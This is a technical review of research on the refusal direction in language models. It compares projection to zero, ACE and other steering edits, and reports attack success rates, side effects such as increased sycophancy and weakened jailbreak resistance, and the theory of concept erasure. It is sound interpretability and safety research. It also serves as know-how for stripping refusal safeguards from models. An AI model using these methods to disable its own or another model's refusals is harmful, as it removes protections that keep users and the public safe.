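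A high cosine doesn't determine the offset either. Expanding the squared lengths gives

α0 = (‖μ+‖² − ‖μ−‖²)/(2‖r‖²) − 1/2

If the two means are equally long, the offset is −1/2, and the origin lies halfway between them along r. Projecting to zero then moves a harmful prompt only halfway to the harmless level. When r is short compared with the means, a small difference in their lengths can change the offset a lot. For example, if ‖r‖ = 1, the harmful mean has length 10.5 and the harmless mean has length 10, the offset is about 4.6.

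Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Dang and Ngo tested, comes close to the halfway case. At the final layer, the average cosine with r was −0.28 for harmless prompts and 0.32 for harmful ones. A cosine of 0 was therefore roughly the midpoint between the two averages rather than the harmless level, and this was one of the models in which projection to zero rarely removed refusal. With Dang and Ngo's correction to r, the averages were 0.00 and 0.58.

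Researchers outside the study of refusal have dealt with shared components for years. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between any two tokens.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that the average cosine between cluster centers in a small language model's activations fell from 0.36 to almost zero after centering. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) instead masks the five coordinates with the largest average activations, both when computing the refusal direction and when projecting onto it.

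Centering does not always improve a comparison. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), it brought models' judgments of word similarity slightly closer to human ones in most cases. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Centering raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, which were the comparisons that mattered for the study. Raw cosines still have some meaning because the origin has a special role in normalization, but a cosine of 0 does not necessarily mean no refusal.

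Researchers still report raw cosines with the refusal direction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous knowledge in open-ended and multiple-choice form. For questions the model mostly refused in open-ended form, the average cosine fell from 0.11 to 0.12 in that form to 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form, which the paper describes as a roughly threefold suppression.

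The threefold ratio depends on taking a cosine of 0 as the baseline. The benign prompts had a cosine of about 0.03 and the harmful reference prompts about 0.34. On a scale where those two levels are 0 and 1, the open-ended questions score about 0.27 and the multiple-choice versions about 0.02, a more than tenfold difference, which strengthens the original conclusion.

If the activations have similar lengths, these cosines imply that the harmless level lies only about a tenth of the gap above the origin at the layer Epifantsev and colleagues examined. Projection to zero and ACE at α = 0 would then have nearly the same target there, yet in the COSMIC results for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, their success rates differed by 21 points. Epifantsev and colleagues computed r from other prompts, and the offset may be larger at other layers that projection also edited. Still, a small offset makes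 it more likely that the 21-point difference came from the choice of vector or the number of edited layers than from an affine representation of refusal.

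## SteeringSafety: effectiveness and side effects in three models

If the harmless mean is the right reference point, ACE should disturb a model's other behavior less than projection to zero does. COSMIC could not test this properly because it measured little beyond refusal and reasoning. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025; final version at ICML 2026) suppressed refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods, then tested each edited model on 16 other datasets, on subjects ranging from flattery to moral judgment.

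### Five recipes for suppressing refusal

The harmful prompts came from SALAD-Bench, a public collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The five methods differ in several ways at once:

| Method | Prompts used to find the vector | Edit | Token positions | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection to zero | Plain requests | Sets the component to 0 | All | All |
| ACE, α = 0 | Plain requests | Sets the component to its harmless mean | All | One |
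| Contrastive activation addition | Multiple-choice questions about whether a request is harmful | Adds a multiple of the vector | After the request | One |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Plain requests | Adds a multiple of the vector | All | One |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | Requests inside a template that names the concept | Adds a multiple of the vector | All | Several |

The first three methods use a difference in means. PCA pools the activations for harmful and harmless prompts and finds the direction along which they vary most. LAT does the same with differences between randomly paired activations. The resulting direction may have little to do with refusal. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the difference between the two means, r, contributes ‖r‖²/4 to the variance along r. If topic or phrasing produces more variance in another direction, PCA may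 return that direction instead.

Siu and colleagues rescaled every vector to length one. This doesn't affect projection or ACE at α = 0. For the three addition methods, they tried integer coefficients from −3 to 3, so an edit at one layer could move an activation by a distance of at most 3. If the harmful and harmless means were 12 apart, the edit would cover at most a quarter of the gap.

### Measuring effectiveness and entanglement

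Effectiveness is the improvement on the target behavior as a share of the largest improvement possible. In *SteeringControl* (2025), the first version of the paper, the researchers gave the formula for one dataset as

effectiveness = (after − before) / (1 − before)

When the aim is to suppress refusal, "before" and "after" are attack success rates (ASRs). If an edit raises the ASR from 5% to 62%, its effectiveness is 0.57/0.95, or 60%.

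Entanglement measures how far the scores on all the other datasets moved:

entanglement = √(average of (after − before)²)

Suppose there are four other datasets, and their scores change by 0, 0, +6 and −8 percentage points. The squares of these changes average 100/4 = 25, and the entanglement is the square root of that average, 5 points. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is then 60/5 = 12.

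Squaring gives large changes extra weight and counts improvements as side effects. Without the 6-point improvement in the example, entanglement would fall to 4 and the ratio would rise to 15. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means steering moved the target behavior the wrong way. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so an edit that barely changes refusal can have the same ratio as one that changes it a lot, if its side effects are small enough.

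### The limit on harmless prompts

Siu and colleagues tested vectors from a range of middle layers and kept the setting that suppressed refusal best on held-out prompts. They first applied the same limit as Arditi and colleagues, discarding any setting whose average KL divergence on Alpaca prompts exceeded 0.1. For one prompt, the divergence is

Σ P log(P/Q)

where P is a token's probability before the edit, Q is its probability after the edit, and the sum runs over all tokens. To see how strict this is, imagine that only two tokens are possible and that the unedited model gives the first one a probability of 90%. An edit that lowers this to 75% has a divergence of 0.07 and passes. Lowering it to 70% gives 0.12, which is too much.

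In Gemma-2-2B, every candidate for projection to zero exceeded the limit, so the benchmark has no standard result for projection in that model. ACE had an acceptable setting. A large offset would explain the difference, because only projection shifts the average harmless prompt. It would also fit the problems with projection in larger Gemma models, both in the COSMIC experiments and in those of Dang and Ngo.

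The number of edited layers is another possible explanation, since projection edited every layer. Siu and colleagues also took vectors only from the last token position, and a wider search might have found a vector that passed.

### How well each method suppressed refusal

The success rates below come from the roughly 170 harmful prompts that the researchers also used to choose settings, so they are probably slightly too high. The ratios come from the separate test prompts.

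| Method | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Llama | ASR, Qwen | Ratio, Gemma | Ratio, Llama | Ratio, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 54.2% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Projection to zero | none | 79.5% | 77.7% | none | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.8% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

PCA and LAT also had little effect, with success rates of at most 6.6% and ratios between −1 and 1. An earlier version of the paper gives slightly lower ratios for Llama and Qwen, such as 7.72 and 9.40 for ACE, but the order of the methods is the same.

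Projection suppressed refusal more often than ACE in the two models where both were tested, by 15 points in Llama and 17 in Qwen. COSMIC found the opposite order in Llama. ACE still has the better ratio in both models, so its side effects must have been smaller. Dividing each success rate by the matching ratio implies an entanglement of about 8 points for ACE and 12 for projection in Llama, and about 6 and 17 in Qwen. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different prompts and ignore the small ASR of the unedited models.

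The failure of contrastive activation addition is weak evidence against addition as an operation, because Cheng and colleagues suppressed refusal in the same Gemma model by subtracting a difference in means. In SteeringSafety, the vector came from questions about harm, so it may have captured the model's representation of harmfulness rather than its tendency to refuse. The edit also skipped the request's tokens, and the cap on its size may have been too low.

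SteeringSafety used Llama Guard 4 to judge whether answers were harmful. Its predecessor could misclassify broken text as harmful. Llama Guard 4's labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 sampled responses, but the sample covered all methods and settings, so it probably contained many plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The benchmark doesn't separately measure the coherence of open-ended answers, which it cuts off at 64 tokens.

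### Which other behaviors changed

Siu and colleagues split entanglement into changes for the worse and changes for the better. The figures below are for steering against refusal, combined over the methods and the three models. The last column gives the share of squared entanglement that came from changes for the worse.

| Group of behaviors | Entanglement, points | Share for the worse |
|---|---|---|
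| Social behavior | 12.9 | 99% |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 92% |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 30% |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% |
| Demographic bias | 2.8 | 88% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% |

Among the social behaviors, sycophancy (agreeing with users uncritically) and user retention (trying to prolong a conversation or build a false friendship) consistently got worse. Results for moral judgment and for agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups got much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen, so a model that answers harmful requests doesn't necessarily endorse harmful views.

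SteeringSafety identifies only GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, as unaffected. In a separate test on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, neither projection nor ACE changed accuracy by more than 3.3 points in the Llama and Qwen models. That test had only 180 questions, so 3.3 points is six questions.

Some of the social effects may come from changing refusal itself rather than damaging a separate behavior. A model can refuse to flatter a user or pretend to be a friend much as it refuses a dangerous request. If these responses share a direction, changing the reference point won't suppress one without affecting the other. Better reference points can only reduce the side effects that come from pushing activations to unusual levels.

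The honesty row complicates the comparison between ACE and projection. In both Llama and Qwen, projection reduced "sneaking", in which a model quietly changes the meaning of a text it is asked to rephrase. Entanglement counts this improvement against projection, which makes projection's ratio look worse. GPT-4o judged sneaking and the social behaviors on about 110 prompts each, and its agreement with human raters on these categories was only moderate to good (average Cohen's kappa 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends rather than precise measurements.

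Steering against hallucination or bias changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than one point on average, but those requests did not include jailbreaks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering toward other behaviors raised the success of jailbreak attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, and attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and refusal. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering against unnecessary refusals made models much easier to jailbreak, even though it preserved their general ability and their refusal of plain harmful requests. An edit with low entanglement in SteeringSafety could therefore still have weakened a model's defenses against jailbreaks.

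### Lifting the limit and steering conditionally

Siu and colleagues repeated the experiments without the limit on harmless prompts. On average, the methods suppressed refusal at least as effectively as before. Across the behaviors they steered, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled.

For refusal, few of the edits behind these averages changed. In Qwen, the search chose the same settings for all five methods with or without the limit. In Llama, the settings also stayed the same for ACE, projection and contrastive addition, but removing the limit raised the success rate on the selection prompts from 6.6% to 52.4% for PCA and from 1.2% to 57.8% for LAT. Addition could therefore suppress refusal in Llama, but only with edits that disturbed harmless prompts too much to meet the limit.

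Without the limit, projection could be used in Gemma and reached a success rate of 72.3%, while ACE rose only from 54.2% to 56.6%. Projection was therefore the stronger attack in all three models when the limit was lifted. The limit had excluded it in Gemma because of its effect on harmless prompts, which attack success doesn't measure.

Conditional steering deals with harmless prompts differently, by leaving them alone. Before editing, the model compares the prompt's activation with a stored vector, and the edit applies only if their cosine similarity is on the right side of a threshold. For projection and ACE, this check separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts almost perfectly in Llama and Qwen, with an F1 score of 0.997, and well in Gemma, with 0.954. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful, and its maximum is 1.)

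Conditional steering suppressed refusal as effectively as unrestricted steering in all three models, while entanglement fell back toward its level under the limit. If a check this accurate controls when to edit, the offset matters much less for harmless prompts because projection no longer moves most of them, but it still determines how far projection moves harmful prompts.

The thresholds for projection and ACE were between about 0.10 and 0.14. One would expect a positive threshold even without an offset, because the midpoint between the two means has a coefficient of α0 + 1/2 along r, which is positive whenever α0 is above −1/2.

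The check works only as well as it separates relevant prompts from others. It performed poorly for steering against bias, probably because the bias questions resemble the Alpaca prompts used to set the threshold. Conditional steering of Llama against answers that contradict a supplied text still made the model less moral, more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Whole recipes rather than offsets

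The affine account predicts ACE's better ratios, but the comparison has the same weaknesses as COSMIC's. Projection edited every layer while ACE edited only one, which could by itself reduce ACE's side effects. The two methods also used different vectors in all three main models.

SteeringSafety also reports tests on smaller Qwen models, one of which allows a closer comparison. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the search chose the same layer for both methods, so they used the same vector, computed from the same prompts and token position. Projection had the higher success rate, 73.5% against 53.0%, and the better ratio, 4.69 against 3.96. In Qwen2.5-3B, the success rates were almost equal, at 71.7% for projection and 71.1% for ACE, and ACE had a slightly better ratio, 8.54 against 7.63. ACE's large advantage in the 7B model is therefore not typical of the family, and it disappeared in the one case where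 the vectors matched. That case still doesn't isolate the offset's effect, because projection again acted at every layer.

ACE had no general advantage on other targets either. When the researchers steered against demographic bias, projection had the better ratio in all three main models, roughly 5–7 compared with 2–4 for ACE. The reference average for bias came from different examples, so this result isn't direct evidence against the affine account of refusal, but it does suggest that restoring an average doesn't reliably limit side effects.

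Siu and colleagues tested only suppressing refusal, not inducing it, and fixed ACE at α = 0. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about standardized steering, which Marshall and colleagues designed ACE to achieve.

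## Which average to subtract: harmless, neutral and topic-matched references

The methods in SteeringSafety took their vectors from different kinds of prompts, so they used different directions as well as different edits. Most of the studies described so far subtract an average over Alpaca prompts. Others use an average over general text, borderline prompts, or harmless prompts on the same topic as the harmful ones. The choice can change the vector's direction, its length and the level that counts as zero.

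### What a raw average contains

The simplest steering vector for a style or topic is the average activation on examples of it, with nothing subtracted. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explained why this often works badly. They wrote each activation as

x = af + b + noise

where f is the feature that the examples share, a is its strength in one example, and b is a vector common to all of the model's activations. Averaging over many examples shrinks the noise but leaves b untouched. If b is much longer than af, the average mostly points along b, whatever the examples were about. Their remedy, mean-centering, subtracts the average activation on a sample of the model's training text, which approximates b.

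They checked this in GPT-2 XL on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories by finding the vocabulary items closest to each vector. For the raw averages, the top five were the same in all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centering, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the science fiction list included "interstellar".

Centering also improved steering. Jorgensen and colleagues added vectors to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to trigger simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. At one layer, centering the averages raised mean accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation, and centering did not help at every layer. The researchers expected it to help most where b was most pronounced, but their measurements did not support this. These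 are early steering results, on models from 2019 and 2021, and none concerns refusal.

*Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), an earlier forum post, shows that the choice of average matters too. Subtracting a broad average from the sports-story activations left a vector whose closest words included "swirling", "clenched" and "longing", which suit dramatic writing in general. Subtracting the average over stories of several genres instead gave "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The first vector still contained what all stories have in common, because the broad average removed only what is common to all text.

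The post also offers a guess about why b exists. Normalization discards length, so if activations were centered on the origin, it would make half a unit of a feature identical to five units. If the center is instead (10, 0) and the feature is (0, 1), the two activations are (10, 0.5) and (10, 5). These point about 3 and 27 degrees away from the center's direction, so they remain distinct after normalization. On this account, a model represents a feature's strength relative to a shared center, which is similar to the affine view of refusal. But the center in this example is perpendicular to the feature, so the offset along the feature is zero.

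For refusal, subtracting the harmless mean already removes b, because the harmful and harmless means both contain it. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that methods based on contrasting prompts center their vectors implicitly. Their gains therefore support subtracting some average when computing a direction, but provide little evidence about the level to which an edit should move activations, because they steered by simply adding the vector.

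### What subtraction can and cannot change

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful mean is (5, 5) and the harmless mean is (3, 4), so r = (2, 1). Adding (0, 10) to every activation leaves r unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The raw harmful mean changes direction, from (5, 5) to (5, 15), and its cosine with r falls from 0.95 to 0.71.

Now suppose a researcher subtracts the overall mean of a pool in which a share p of the prompts is harmful. That mean is

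μ = pμ+ + (1 − p)μ−

and subtracting it from the harmful mean gives

μ+ − μ = (1 − p)μ+ − (1 − p)μ− = (1 − p)r

The result is shorter than r but has the same direction. An average from a third corpus, with mean n, is different:

μ+ − n = r + (μ− − n)

The extra term contains whatever separates ordinary harmless prompts from that corpus, such as being a question or coming inside a chat template. Unless this term happens to be parallel to r, the direction turns. In numbers:

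| Average subtracted from (5, 5) | Value | Result | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mean | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Pool, half harmful | (4, 4.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Pool, 90% harmful | (4.8, 4.9) | (0.2, 0.1) | 1 |
| Third corpus | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 0.65 |

Projection to zero gives the same result for the first three rows, but activation addition does not. With the half-harmful pool, adding the vector once covers only half the distance between the two means, and a researcher who kept the old coefficient might conclude that the direction was weak.

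For ACE, the pool changes the scale predictably. If a fraction p of the pool is harmful, the pool's mean μ is the reference level, and μ+ − μ is the vector, then a setting of 0 puts the component at α0 + p, a fraction p of the way from the harmless mean to the harmful one. A setting of 1 still reaches the harmful mean, but reaching the harmless mean takes a setting of −p/(1 − p), which is −1 for a half-harmful pool.

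Using the third corpus as the reference does more damage. In the example, the harmless mean is 0.65 on a scale where this corpus's mean is 0 and the harmful mean is 1. The scale mostly measures the difference between chat requests and other text, so an edit that moved every activation to 0 would also remove that difference, including from harmless requests.

### Borderline prompts as the reference

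"Neutral" can also refer to prompts on the border between two behaviors. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used such prompts to find a direction for gender. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's next word would be female minus the probability that it would be male, and treated prompts with scores near zero as neutral. They used the neutral mean because the neutral position may not be at the origin.

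Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, adapted the method to refusal. They sampled the opening words of several responses to each prompt and matched them against lists of phrases. Each opening s received a value f(s) of 1 for refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if neither was clear. The prompt's score is the average weighted by probability:

refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

This sorts prompts by what the model does with them, whereas the usual method sorts them by whether the request is harmful. Let o be the mean activation of prompts with scores near zero. For the prompts that the model refuses, the researchers compute

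v_refuse = Σ refusal(x)(h(x) − o) / Σ refusal(x)

where h(x) is the activation at the last token. They compute v_comply in the same way from the prompts it answers. The direction is the difference after each vector has been rescaled to length one:

v = v_refuse/‖v_refuse‖ − v_comply/‖v_comply‖

Without the rescaling, o would cancel, but with it, o affects the direction. Suppose the refused and answered prompts have means of (5, 5) and (3, 4), and the neutral mean is (5, 4). Relative to the neutral mean, the two groups lie at (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Their plain difference is still (2, 1), but the difference between the rescaled vectors is (0, 1) − (−1, 0) = (1, 1), so the direction has turned by about 18 degrees. A neutral mean lying exactly between the two groups would not have turned it.

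Cyberey and colleagues compared their gender vectors, which use a neutral mean, with ordinary difference-in-means vectors in eight models. The component along the new vector correlated better with the model's gender bias in six models and equally well in the other two. The largest gain was in Qwen 7B, from 0.69 to 0.88. Removing the component also left less bias in six models, the same amount in one and slightly more in another. But the new method also weights prompts by their scores, rescales the two groups and often selected a different layer, so the comparison does not show which of these changes helped.

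A transfer test in the same study shows the effect of the zero point more clearly. The researchers applied the gender vector for Qwen 1.8B to a new task, filling in a missing pronoun. The component along the vector still correlated with bias at 0.82, but it was positive for most prompts, including many that leaned male. Removing it therefore corrected the male-leaning prompts too little, and a larger coefficient did not help. More of the bias scores moved close to zero when the researchers first subtracted the mean activation, computed from a third of the new prompts.

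So the direction transferred, but the zero point had to be measured again. Correlation could not have revealed the problem because adding a constant doesn't change it. If refusal behaves similarly, a harmless mean computed from Alpaca could be the wrong zero point for long documents or requests for code, even where r still works. The result is one of the clearer cases for an affine correction, though it comes from one small model and concerns gender rather than refusal.

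For refusal, Cyberey and Evans used the neutral mean as the reference level of the edit as well:

h′ = h − ((h − o)·v̂)v̂ + λk v̂

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length one, and k is roughly the component, measured from o, at which the model always refuses. The formula has the same form as ACE's, but uses borderline prompts in place of harmless ones. Setting λ = 0 should therefore make the model about equally likely to refuse or comply, while ACE at 0 should make it comply. In their experiments, the probability of refusing harmful prompts was around 0.5 at λ = 0. They found the same pattern with a vector for a different behavior, in which a reasoning model skips its written reasoning on politically sensitive questions. At λ = 0 the model was about equally likely to reason or to skip.

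Setting λ to either end of its range also worked fairly well. On JailbreakBench, λ = −1 lowered the average probability of refusal from 0.66–0.97 to 0.02–0.16 across eight models. On Alpaca prompts, λ = 1 raised it from at most 0.03 to at least 0.93 in six models, but only to 0.47 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in Yi 1.5 6B.

The zero points used by ACE and this method can therefore both be valid. "No refusal" and "undecided" are different levels on the same line, and a researcher can use either as the reference, provided the settings are interpreted relative to that choice. The results are evidence against the idea that a single activation marks the absence of refusal for every purpose.

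### Correcting for spread, and matching the topic

A difference in means ignores how much the activations vary within each group. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, divided out that variation. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the prompts that the model answers, their ridge estimator is

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_refuse − μ_comply)

The small constant λ, unrelated to the steering setting above, keeps the inverse stable when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. Suppose the difference in means is (2, 1), the variance of answered prompts is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and λ is negligible. The estimator divides the entries by 4 and 1, which gives (0.5, 1), so the direction is now closer to the second axis. The means differ more along the first axis, but the estimator gives that axis less weight because answered prompts also vary more along it.

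A second version adds score weights and a neutral offset o. The offset cancels in the difference between the means, because here the researchers do not rescale the two groups separately. It survives in the covariance, at least as the paper prints the formula, which subtracts an already centered mean from activations that are not centered. If m is the weighted mean of the answered prompts, each deviation becomes h − (m − o) = (h − m) + o, and averaging over prompts gives

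Σ_printed = Σ + ooᵀ

When o is long, this makes the answered prompts appear to vary greatly along o. The inverse then suppresses that direction, leaving v nearly perpendicular to o. Dang and Ngo's correction, which removes r's component along the harmless mean, has a similar effect. If the code centers the activations first, the extra term disappears and the neutral offset does not affect v.

The researchers tested four estimators on Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model that refused or deflected 92% of a set of politically sensitive questions about China. They wanted to remove those refusals while keeping the model's 99% refusal rate on harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They computed each vector from two collections of prompts. The China-centric collection contrasts sensitive and ordinary questions about China. The extended collection adds more political questions, code, mathematics and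 everyday conversation.

| Estimator | Political refusals, China-centric | Harmful refusals, China-centric | Political refusals, extended | Harmful refusals, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 33% | 81% | 59% | 92% |
| Ridge | 27% | 82% | 67% | 87% |
| Weighted, neutral offset | 55% | 91% | 34% | 84% |
| Weighted ridge, neutral offset | 47% | 90% | 24% | 99% |

The two simple estimators did better on political refusals with the China-centric prompts, and the two weighted ones did better with the extended prompts. García-Ferrero and colleagues attribute the reversal to the China-centric set having too few neutral examples to give a meaningful offset. That could explain the third estimator's results, but it is a less natural explanation for the fourth's, where the offset either cancels or enters only through the covariance. The score weights also changed, and a search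 chose the number of layers and the steering strength separately for each run.

The best result, 24% with refusals of harmful requests intact, did not carry over to smaller models. In two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, the same estimator reduced political refusals to about a third, but it also lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 78% in one model and from 99% to 55% in the other.

The search also included both plain addition and an edit that first moves each activation to the neutral level, and it selected plain addition in every case. The criterion was to reach a target reduction in refusals while changing the probability of normal answers as little as possible. An edit that sets the component is at a disadvantage on that criterion because it also changes answers to harmless prompts, as in Dang and Ngo's experiment.

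The first row of the table concerns topic matching. If every refused prompt is about Chinese politics and every answered prompt is about cooking or algebra, r contains the topic as well as the refusal. Subtracting the average of answered prompts on the same topic should cancel much of the topic component. With matched prompts, steering along the difference in means lowered the refusal rate on the political questions from 92% to 33%, compared with 59% for the broader collection. It also reduced refusals of harmful requests more, which would make sense if the vector had lost some of its political content and kept a more general refusal component. But the refused prompts also differed between the collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

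Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, reports the opposite for one small model, in which harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones by topic yielded ineffective directions. Sampling noise could contribute in such cases. The more similar the two sets of prompts are, the shorter the difference vector between them, and the more the same amount of noise can change its direction. A vector from matched prompts may therefore be purer in principle but less accurate when the sets are small. Neither result shows whether matching helps in general.

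### Prompts that only look harmful

Another contrast replaces the harmful prompts and keeps the harmless reference. Models sometimes refuse safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* subtracts the harmless mean from the mean of such pseudo-harmful prompts, keeping only those that the model tends to refuse:

w = μ_pseudo − μ−

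The vector w captures justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, because both follow from words that suggest danger and end in the same kind of answer. Setting the component along w to zero in Llama 2 7B raised compliance on a difficult set of pseudo-harmful prompts from 15% to 100%, but it also raised compliance on harmful prompts from 2% to 46%.

The researchers therefore removed from w its component along the ordinary refusal direction:

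w′ = w − proj(w)

where the projection is onto r. In the running example, let the pseudo-harmful mean be (4, 6). Then w = (1, 2), its projection onto r = (2, 1) is (1.6, 0.8), and w′ = (−0.6, 1.2). Since w′ is perpendicular to r, projecting it out cannot change the gap between the harmful and harmless means. It also leaves the pseudo-harmful mean 80% of the way from the harmless level to the harmful one along r. If refusal depends partly on r, some mistaken refusals should remain.

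That is roughly what happened when w′ replaced w. Llama 2 7B complied with 66% of the pseudo-harmful prompts and only 3% of the harmful ones. Across five models from the Gemma and Llama families, compliance rose by 13 to 51 points on the pseudo-harmful prompts and changed by less than 4 points on comparable harmful prompts. The researchers could also subtract only part of the projection, which removed more mistaken refusals but risked weakening justified ones.

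Here the harmless mean was the reference throughout, and the extra step was to protect a second direction. Centering cannot do this, because subtracting a constant from every activation would have left w, r and their overlap unchanged.

### When the model refuses the reference prompts too

The harmless mean is a useful reference because the model answers harmless prompts. *COSMIC* includes a test in which this was no longer true. In the stress test described earlier, a system prompt ordering the model to refuse everything applied only to the validation prompts. In a second run, the researchers applied it to the training prompts as well, so both means came from prompts that the model was refusing. They again tested the edits without the system prompt. The resulting attack success rates were:

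| Model | Projection, normal training prompts | Projection, all refused | ACE, normal training prompts | ACE, all refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 84% | 84% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 17% | 57% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 55% | 81% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 38% | 78% | 11% |

An instruction to refuse every prompt can make the harmless mean a bad reference. Suppose the instruction adds r = (2, 1) to every activation. In the running example, the harmful mean becomes (7, 6) and the harmless mean becomes (5, 5). Their difference is still (2, 1), so projection to zero is unaffected. But the harmless mean now equals the harmful mean without the instruction, so ACE with α = 0 moves harmful prompts to the level where the model usually refuses them.

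Alternatively, the order may raise only the harmless prompts, because the model was going to refuse the harmful ones anyway. If it raises the harmless prompts by the whole gap, both means are (5, 5) and their difference is zero. In practice, only noise and differences in topic would remain, and neither edit should work.

Llama-3.1-8B resembles the first case. Projection improved by 21 points, while ACE removed refusal about half as often as before. ACE still induced refusal on 96% of harmless prompts, almost the same as before. A good direction with a reference level set too high would produce this combination. Qwen2.5-72B resembles the second case. Both edits failed to remove refusal, and both induced it on only 1% of harmless prompts, down from 63%.

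Gemma-2-9B falls somewhere between. ACE lost far more than projection did, as expected from a spoiled level. But its rate of induced refusal also dropped, from 98% to 46%, which a level that was merely too high would not cause. The results for Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. Its direction must come largely from a difference that persists when the model refuses both kinds of prompt, such as harmfulness or subject matter, and the instruction to refuse cannot have moved the harmless mean far along that direction.

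These interpretations are tentative because the selection procedure could choose a new layer and token position in each run, and the two edits again covered different numbers of layers. Still, the Llama-3.1-8B result is hard to explain by the quality of the vector alone. It suggests that ACE depends on its reference prompts for both the direction and the level, whereas projection to zero depends on them only for the direction. Using a measured average as the zero point helps only if the average comes from prompts that show the intended behavior.

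### Centering paired differences

Centering can also remove the direction a researcher is looking for. Suppose each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one, d is the difference between their activations, and r is the average of these differences. Two standard ways to find the main direction among the differences are principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts r first, and singular value decomposition (SVD), which researchers can apply without subtracting anything. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* used both.

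For a direction u of length one, the uncentered method maximizes the average of (d·u)², which splits into two parts:

average of (d·u)² = (r·u)² + variance of d·u

PCA centers the data and then finds the direction of greatest variance, so it ignores the mean. Suppose two pairs have differences (2, 2) and (2, 0), with mean r = (2, 1). Centering removes the first entry, because it is the same in both pairs, and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). PCA then returns (0, 1), whose cosine with r is 0.45. Without centering, the method returns a direction close to (1, 0.62), whose cosine with r is above 0.99.

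SteeringSafety did not have this problem because it ran PCA on the pooled activations, where the gap between the two groups adds to the variance. If PCA is run on the differences between the groups' activations instead, the gap is the mean of the data, so centering removes it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the paper lists the uncentered decomposition and a clustering method, but not PCA, as giving effective control of safety refusals. With a single cluster, the clustering method gives the average difference. In Qwen2.5-3B, all three methods worked. Even after the mean is subtracted, PCA can recover a useful direction if the differences vary mainly along r, for instance because the model refuses some harmful prompts much more firmly than others.

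## What the theory of affine erasure and steering says about the offset

Few experiments on refusal vary the reference level alone, so its importance remains uncertain. We can use mathematics to answer the narrower question of which constant term is best, given a goal for the edit and a measure of the damage it does. The answer depends on whether the goal is to hide the difference between harmful and harmless prompts or to make harmful prompts look harmless.

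### When a linear classifier can only guess

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) studies how to erase a concept from activations so that linear classifiers can't recover it. A linear classifier computes a score w·v + k from an activation v. The constant k makes this score affine, but "linear classifier" is the standard name. Activations "linearly guard" a label if no such classifier predicts the label better than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the usual ones for training classifiers.

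Belrose and colleagues proved that activations linearly guard a label exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. For refusal, the edit must therefore make the mean activation on harmful prompts equal the mean on harmless prompts.

In one half of the proof, the two classes have the same mean activation, and therefore the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing every score by the average for its class cannot increase the average loss, so a classifier that always outputs this shared average does at least as well as the original. In the other half, the means differ, and giving the best constant classifier a small weight along the difference between them reduces its loss.

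Making the class means equal doesn't remove all information about a concept. Suppose every harmless activation lies at 8 on some axis, while harmful ones lie at 6 or 10 equally often. Both means are 8, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss can't achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. But a rule that checks whether an activation is more than 1 away from 8 classifies every prompt correctly. The later layers of a chat model are nonlinear and could in principle use such a rule.

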